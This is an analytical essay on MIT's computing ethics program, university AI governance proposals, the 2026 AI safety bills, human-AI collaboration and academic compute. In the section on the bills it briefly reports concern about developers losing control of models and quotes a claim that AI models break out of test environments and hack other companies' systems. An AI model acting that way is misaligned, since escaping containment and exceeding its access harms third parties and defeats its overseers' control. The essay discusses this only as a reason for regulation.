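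The best evidence on embedded ethics therefore comes from elsewhere. Harvard began its program, Embedded EthiCS, in 2017 and has since helped Stanford, Toronto, and others start their own, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025). *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) reports that in short surveys after each pilot session, more than 80 percent of students in every course agreed that the session was interesting. But Lattman's article in Harvard's student newspaper, *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, found that few students took the program seriously and many called it "funny-bad". Whether students enjoy a class also doesn't show whether they learn from it.

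Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto used a stronger design. They added two modules on COVID-19 contact tracing to a second programming course, where students had to argue for an assigned party, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. Students in a different course without the modules were the comparison group. The students filled in surveys at the start and end of the study, according to Somerset, in *Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*. Interest in ethics, and confidence in identifying and raising ethical issues, increased significantly after the modules. But the two groups were taking different courses, so they may have differed in other ways, and the surveys measured students' confidence in raising issues, not whether they later raised any.

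A follow-up found that several modules in a semester raised confidence no more than one did. Scores fell between semesters and recovered after a new module. Horton and colleagues concluded that "a modest number of periodic exposures" over a degree might be enough, according to the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations*. This is encouraging for SERC, whose material is spread thinly. It also suggests that the effect of one good first-year lab won't last.

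Other studies have had similar results. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) reports positive results from Northeastern University's program but warns that the popularity of embedded ethics has outpaced the evidence for it. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (2025), students who had taken some computing ethics scored higher on a measure of personal effectiveness, even after adjustment for demographics. The link with valuing diverse perspectives was weaker. Students who already felt effective may have been more likely to choose an ethics course.

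There is much less evidence about what students do later. In 2024 the Toronto team asked students who had gone on to work placements whether the modules had helped them there. The answers suggested some benefit, but the team said the question needed more study. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) reports that the effect of ethics teaching in these courses on students' reasoning in later technical courses is untested.

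### Incentives at work

Critics of embedded ethics object that it does not change incentives. An engineer may see a problem and still say nothing because the company rewards her for shipping the product.

Abdalla and colleagues looked for this in the job search, which is often a computing student's first big ethical decision. They surveyed 129 students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from institutions that taught some AI ethics. Respondents ranked their priorities, named companies they had applied to, and said what uses of their work would trouble them. The researchers asked respondents to explain conflicting answers, such as worrying about military work but applying to Amazon or Alphabet. Most ranked pay, location, and workplace culture above ethics. Many said they needed the money or that unethical employers were impossible to avoid, and one was ready to "take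 an internship from Satan" to escape homelessness.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, and the survey had no comparison group of students without ethics teaching, who might have cared even less. Still, the answers fit the objection well, because the respondents could identify the problem and applied anyway. Interviews with working engineers suggest a further difficulty, since their concerns were usually about how others would use a product, which they had little power to change. Earlier research by David Widder and colleagues found the same.

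People can't act on a problem they haven't noticed, so teaching them to notice seems worthwhile even if it isn't enough. Still, that limit makes embedded ethics a modest measure. MIT could do more about incentives on its own campus, where it controls hiring, promotion, and research money. The 2019 working group suggested giving weight to social and ethical considerations in faculty hiring and asking researchers to discuss the implications of their work in proposals. SERC's seed grants are a small step in that direction, since they pay researchers to take up these questions.

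### The charge of delaying regulation

Rodrigo Ochigame made a more hostile argument in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (The Intercept, 2019), after 14 months as a graduate researcher in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame charged that technology companies promoted academic work on "ethical AI" to avoid legally enforceable limits on their products. A government can leave facial recognition to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments, or restrict or ban it. Companies can accept voluntary principles and adjustments that don't hurt profits, and research on making systems less biased supports both.

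Ochigame's main example was a dispute over algorithms that help courts decide whom to jail before trial. The Media Lab belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group founded by large technology companies. Ochigame and several colleagues had concluded that courts should not use these tools, but the Partnership drafted a statement to California officials that focused on minimum requirements for using them. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" such criticism.

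The article was about the Media Lab, and SERC had barely begun. The article mentions the college briefly, once as an institution headed by an Amazon board member and once for its launch celebration, where Kissinger spoke. The one direct connection is that Ito had belonged to the Nobles and Shah working group. He resigned from his MIT posts in 2019 over his financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

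The content of SERC's material is a better defense of the program than its funding. The outside funders it names for its scholars and its prize, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and MAC3 Philanthropies, are philanthropies, but much of the money for the Media Lab's ethics work also came through philanthropy, from technology investors. SERC's first set of case studies included "The Dangers of Risk Prediction in the Criminal Justice System", about the same kind of algorithm that Ochigame opposed, and one of this year's scholars' projects is called "Big Tech and the State". Ochigame also conceded that some research on AI ethics was useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences. MIT OpenCourseWare credits Ochigame with helping to write SERC's machine learning labs, which would be unlikely if the program were meant to keep critics quiet.

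Ochigame's evidence concerned lobbying over a bill, not lab exercises, so it does not show that teaching ethics delays laws. The charge comes closest to fitting SERC in a comment Kaiser made to Zimmerman in 2020 about proposals to ban facial recognition software in Cambridge and Somerville, the cities around MIT. "All-or-nothing solutions might not be the best way to go," he said, and he suggested bringing residents and MIT people together to talk. Ochigame would recognize that as the moderate position that suits industry. But the precedent Kaiser gave was Cambridge's debate over recombinant DNA in the 1970s, which ended in regulation.

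## Universities' part in AI research and governance

In the autumn of 2023, Huttenlocher published *A Framework for U.S. AI Governance* with Ozdaglar and David Goldston, who directs MIT's Washington office. They argued that the United States should govern AI mainly by extending its existing laws. Thirteen scholars advised them, including the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor, and Simon Johnson. Colleagues wrote four companion briefs on narrower subjects, such as AI and jobs, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing's *AI Policy Briefs*.

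In MIT's announcement, Goldston said the university felt an obligation to help because it is among those creating the technology. Huttenlocher argued that the country will need "policymakers who think about social systems and technology together", and that universities have expertise in both. He makes much the same argument for computing bilinguals.

### Existing law first

The brief's first rule is that if the law regulates an activity when people do it, it should also regulate that activity when they use AI to do it, and the same agency should enforce the rule in both cases. This covers hiring, medicine, finance, and government decisions such as whether to grant bail. Huttenlocher defended the rule as practical because society has already worked out which activities are risky, but he added, "We're not saying that's sufficient." The authors contrasted their approach with that of the European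 Union, which was then writing a law specifically for AI.

They saw two complications. Some laws depend on what a person intended, and an AI system has no intentions in the relevant sense, although its developer or user may. AI can also do things that people can't, such as watch a whole city at once, and they would accept stricter rules for AI than for humans in those cases. They also wanted the government to require a visible label and a machine-readable mark on every AI-generated image.

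Under the second rule, a provider must state what a system is for before anyone uses it. Regulators could prescribe how to write these statements, or courts and customers could work it out case by case. The paper describes the case-by-case route as more flexible but riskier, because it depends on buyers knowing what to ask for and being able to enforce the provider's promises.

### Who answers for a diagnostic tool

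Suppose a start-up sells a hospital a tool that suggests diagnoses to doctors from photographs of skin, and the tool runs on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI company. Huttenlocher and his co-authors call such an arrangement an "AI stack" because one system sits on top of another.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate the tool, even if Congress created a separate agency for AI, because medical diagnosis is already the FDA's responsibility. The start-up's statement of purpose, "suggests diagnoses of skin conditions to doctors", would confirm that the FDA's rules apply and make clear to the hospital what it is buying.

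An auditor could test the tool before the sale, using photographs with known diagnoses. But the people in those photographs may differ from the hospital's patients, for instance in age or skin color, so a good result might not hold at the hospital. Auditing the tool once it is in use avoids that problem but requires access to confidential records. Huttenlocher and colleagues warned that a company can easily manipulate an audit to hide a fault, so they wanted public standards. The standards could come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology or from a nonprofit like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Courts could also treat a company more harshly if its product failed and it had skipped the audit.

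If the tool missed a melanoma, the start-up and the hospital would bear most of the responsibility, as the provider and user of the finished service. The AI company might share it if its model had not performed as promised. If a doctor had instead used the tool to read a chest X-ray, the start-up might escape blame. The paper calls this a "fork in the toaster" case, where the user should have known better. In most cases the provider would still have to show that the misuse was obviously irresponsible and that the provider could not have foreseen or prevented it.

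The plan's weak point is its reliance on the AI company's promise. A start-up that depends on one of a few large suppliers has little power to demand a guarantee, and a supplier that promises nothing about skin photographs breaks no promise if its model misreads them. The authors acknowledged that their plan assumes a legal system in which buyers can demand and enforce such terms. Leaving most of the liability with the company that sells the finished service also benefits firms that rent out models, including Amazon, where Huttenlocher is a director. The rule is still defensible, because the start-up chose to use the model for medicine and is best placed to test it there.

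### Models without a single purpose

Rules for each sector work less well for the developer of the underlying model. The developer can't list every use in advance, and some dangers arise before anyone has used the model in a regulated field. If a model helps someone break into computer systems, for example, no existing agency is clearly in charge, because the activity falls outside regulated fields such as medicine and lending. European law addresses this by placing duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, based on the models' capabilities and the computing power behind them, whatever the intended use.

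Huttenlocher and his co-authors anticipated the objection. They suggested that the government could:

- make developers disclose whether they intend particular uses, such as medical advice, and put guardrails on uses they do not intend;
- make developers monitor their models after release, as drug companies often must with medicines;
- require a pilot before wide release;
- impose heavier liability for harmful uses that a developer could have foreseen but did not guard against or clearly warn about.

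Under the last of these, if a patient skipped the hospital and got a bad diagnosis from a general chatbot, the chatbot's developer could be liable, because that use is very easy to foresee. Open-source developers would also have to state intended uses and add guardrails, and anyone who built a service on an open model would be responsible for how the service behaved.

The brief said the country "may need" a new federal agency, with as narrow a scope as possible, to handle whatever was left over. An industry body could do much of the detailed work under government supervision, as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does for stockbrokers. Huttenlocher was keener on this idea than the brief's cautious wording suggests. He told MIT that any government considering a new agency "should really look at" this structure, and that it did not mean "handing over the keys to the store".

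This answers the objection for products that people can buy or use, but it is much weaker on what happens inside an AI company before release. The brief's examples of danger are mostly deepfakes, surveillance, manipulation, and bias, and the brief does not discuss a developer losing control of a model. That omission was common in 2023, because most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions, but it is serious now that models act on their own for hours.

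### The bills of late 2026

Members of Congress have since started with the developers instead. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious proposals, none of them yet law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

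| Proposal | Who would test models | Where it differs most |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 policy brief | Providers, users, outside auditors, or government, depending on the use | Existing agencies come first, and a new one covers only what they can't |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Developers need approval before they release a model |
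| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act is the bill closest to the brief. Under a July version, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license and oversee the outside organizations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act section by section* (2026). Trahan has since revised that version. Its arrangement resembles the supervised auditors that Huttenlocher and his co-authors had in mind, though their industry body would also write standards. The similarity is not evidence that the brief influenced the bill, since financial regulators have worked this way for decades.

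The SAFE AI Act departs furthest from the brief. Evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the regulator could require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues note that this could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The brief has no real counterpart to this liability, since it divides responsibility between providers and users according to what each promised, intended, or should have known, whereas the bill deals with harm that a model does without being asked. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs gave the reason when she complained that AI companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline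 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The two approaches are compatible. The FDA could keep responsibility for the skin tool while a Commerce regulator oversaw the model it runs on, which is roughly the division of labor in the brief. But Huttenlocher and his co-authors treated the new agency as a last resort, while the sponsors of all three bills now treat it as the first step. On powerful general-purpose models, the sponsors have the better argument, because waiting for a harmful use to appear in a regulated sector leaves the largest risks to the companies' own judgment.

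How soon AI rules take effect may matter more than how they are designed. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, no earlier than mid-2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. The White House has moved faster on audits, and its SI Force has given the developers of the most advanced models until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. Universities could train these auditors and develop their methods, and the brief's warning about manipulated audits applies directly to them.

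### Measuring people and AI together

Huttenlocher wants more research on what people and AI can do together. He started his 2026 EmTech AI talk from the claim that AI is a different form of intelligence from the human kind. A person's decisions reflect experience, a moral sense, and knowledge of what will happen to family and coworkers. He said a model can be very good at appearing to follow moral judgment, but the difference between appearing to follow it and actually following it becomes extremely important in an emergency. He thinks this difference comes from how machines learn and will not disappear with better models.

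The difference between human and machine thinking can also be useful. Huttenlocher pointed out that developers now rely less on human examples and more on other sources, such as games that AI systems play against each other. Some systems learn from raw sensor data, such as the noises factory machines make before a breakdown. He argued that two people who think differently will usually find a better answer than two who think exactly alike, and that the same should be true of a person and a machine.

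Huttenlocher traced MIT's interest in collaboration between people and computers back to J.C.R. Licklider, a professor there in the 1960s. Most of the field instead focused on copying people, as in Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for a human. Huttenlocher thinks this focus led researchers to neglect collaboration. He does not want them to stop building stand-alone systems, which he said were "paying off a lot".

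Huttenlocher thinks collaboration between people and AI is harder to study than a model working alone because it is harder to measure. To test a model, researchers give it a set of problems and count the right answers, and even then they may doubt that the problems resemble real use. To test collaboration, they need to know how much better a person and an AI do together than either does alone. He said that even framing this as a benchmark was a challenge, before trying to adapt it to a particular workplace.

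Such a benchmark would have to measure how well a person and an AI perform together, which the AI's score alone doesn't show. Suppose an AI reads 95 of 100 medical scans correctly, a doctor reads 85 correctly, and the doctor has the final word. If she always trusts her own reading, the pair gets 85 right, so the AI has added nothing. If she always defers to the AI, they get 95, the same as the AI alone. They can beat 95 only if she corrects more of the AI's mistakes than she introduces by overruling it when it is right.

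Partnerships between people and AI models are also difficult to study in practice. People vary in skill, improve with practice and can't solve the same problem afresh twice, so researchers need many participants. Participants are also expensive, as the human experts in the TasteVal experiments were. By the time researchers finish a careful study of a partnership, the model they studied may be out of date.

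Huttenlocher also asked that AI systems become "legible", meaning that people can get some understanding of what a system was doing. He distinguished this from a system that explains or justifies itself. Senior programmers tell him that when AI-written code has a subtle bug, it is best to throw the code out and have a person rewrite it. To find such a bug, a programmer normally tries to work out what the author was thinking, but with AI there is no such line of thought to recover. He said researchers working on interpretable AI have so far worried more about bias and ethics than about helping people work with a system.

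He had taken a related position in the 2023 brief, where he and his co-authors doubted that accurate, understandable explanations of an AI system's conclusions would ever be possible, but thought developers could show which factors had influenced a result. In the scan example, such information might help the doctor spot the AI's five mistakes. The partnership therefore depends on legibility, which is probably the stronger half of his research agenda.

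The weaker half of Huttenlocher's argument is the assumption that people will always have something to add. Sasha Rakhlin, who directs MIT's Statistics and Data Science Center, told MIT News in October 2026 that "we should not assume that abstraction, judgment, or problem formulation will remain beyond AI". He advised universities to prepare for AI that is smarter than everyone in many, perhaps most, aspects of intellectual work. Even if machines always differ from people, as Huttenlocher believes, a person and a machine together could do worse than the machine alone. If an AI read 99.9 percent of medical scans correctly, for example, most of a doctor's corrections would probably be mistakes. She would still have reason to want legible systems, to check that they were doing what their makers claimed.

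### Whether universities have enough computing power

Research on collaboration depends heavily on doctors, programmers, and other participants, and universities have good access to them. But universities are far behind in compute, the processing power needed to train and study large models, which comes mostly from specialized chips such as GPUs.

In the 2023 brief, Huttenlocher and his co-authors asked the government to spend more on public research, especially on large systems "upon which other AI systems are built". His colleague Daniela Rus, the director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in The Boston Globe that academia needs a shared research cloud so that researchers can "efficiently share resources", according to MIT News.

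At EmTech AI, an audience member asked Huttenlocher whether AI would still depend on data, algorithms, and computing power in five or ten years. He expected it would for a long time. But according to the transcript from MIT, he said better algorithms "can change the computing power picture a lot", and that people were overlooking this because algorithms had not been advancing as quickly as they might.

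Universities could still contribute new algorithms, since developing one may need only a good idea and a modest test. But a new algorithm would not close the gap with companies. If it made training ten times cheaper, a university could train a model that had previously cost ten times its budget, but a company with hundreds of times as many chips could use the same algorithm.

Universities have far fewer GPUs than the largest technology companies. Harvard has a cluster of roughly 1,100, which is big for a university. In 2025, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defense research center, introduced a machine with more than 600. Meta planned to own about 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, more than 300 times Harvard's total, and the largest companies have kept building since. The comparison overstates the difference in research capacity because Meta uses many of its chips to run products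 for the public, but even a tenth of them would be more than 30 times what Harvard has.

Two papers published in 2024 reached different conclusions about how much the gap in compute between academia and industry mattered. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that all-academic teams had become less common in the research that needs the most compute, particularly on the large general-purpose models known as foundation models. Academics had turned instead to open models that companies had already trained. Besiroglu and colleagues worried that outsiders would be less able to scrutinize the most influential systems. Rebecca Gelles and colleagues drew on a 2022 survey of more than 500 AI researchers and found little evidence that those in industry used significantly more compute than academics. Respondents worried more about shortages of talent and data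 than of compute, with little difference between academics and people in industry.

Both studies can be right because they looked at different people. Besiroglu and colleagues studied who works on the largest models, while Gelles and colleagues asked a broad range of researchers about their own projects. For example, if 95 of 100 industry researchers used eight chips each and the other five used 10,000 each, a typical researcher in the group would use about as many chips as a professor, but five people would have more than 98 percent of the chips. The survey fits this explanation, since the researchers who wanted more compute were mainly those who already used a lot.

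Researchers also choose projects that fit the compute they have. A professor who gave up on training large models and now studies small ones may truthfully report that she has enough compute, even though the shortage changed her career. A survey about current projects will tend to miss this effect, which will show up in a count of who publishes on large models. The evidence therefore supports a narrow version of the shortage claim, that most academics could do the work they chose but very few could do independent research at the scale of the leading companies.

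The companies' machines have grown since then, which makes the narrow claim stronger. AI has also begun to do research itself. Rakhlin noted that models went from gold-medal performance in a student mathematics competition to new research results in about a year. A mathematician who once needed only paper now benefits from running a powerful model for hours, so a shortage of compute can affect departments that never used to need compute. Much of this work requires only rented access to a model, and at the prices in TasteVal most research grants could cover it. But a university that rents depends on what the company charges and which models it lets outsiders use, and the university can't examine how those models were trained.

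Public remedies are smaller in scale. In January 2024, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of a national AI research resource, which gives academics access to computers and models contributed by agencies and companies. Later that year, Massachusetts announced a shared AI computing resource at a data center in Holyoke that MIT, Harvard, and other universities run together. The state expected the joint investment to exceed $100 million over five years. Spending $100 million entirely on chips at about $30,000 each would buy about 3,300, three times as many as in Harvard's cluster. Universities could use that many to study medium-sized models in depth and test ideas for better algorithms, but not to train rivals to the leading companies' models. To scrutinize the companies' models, they will need permission or a law that requires access.
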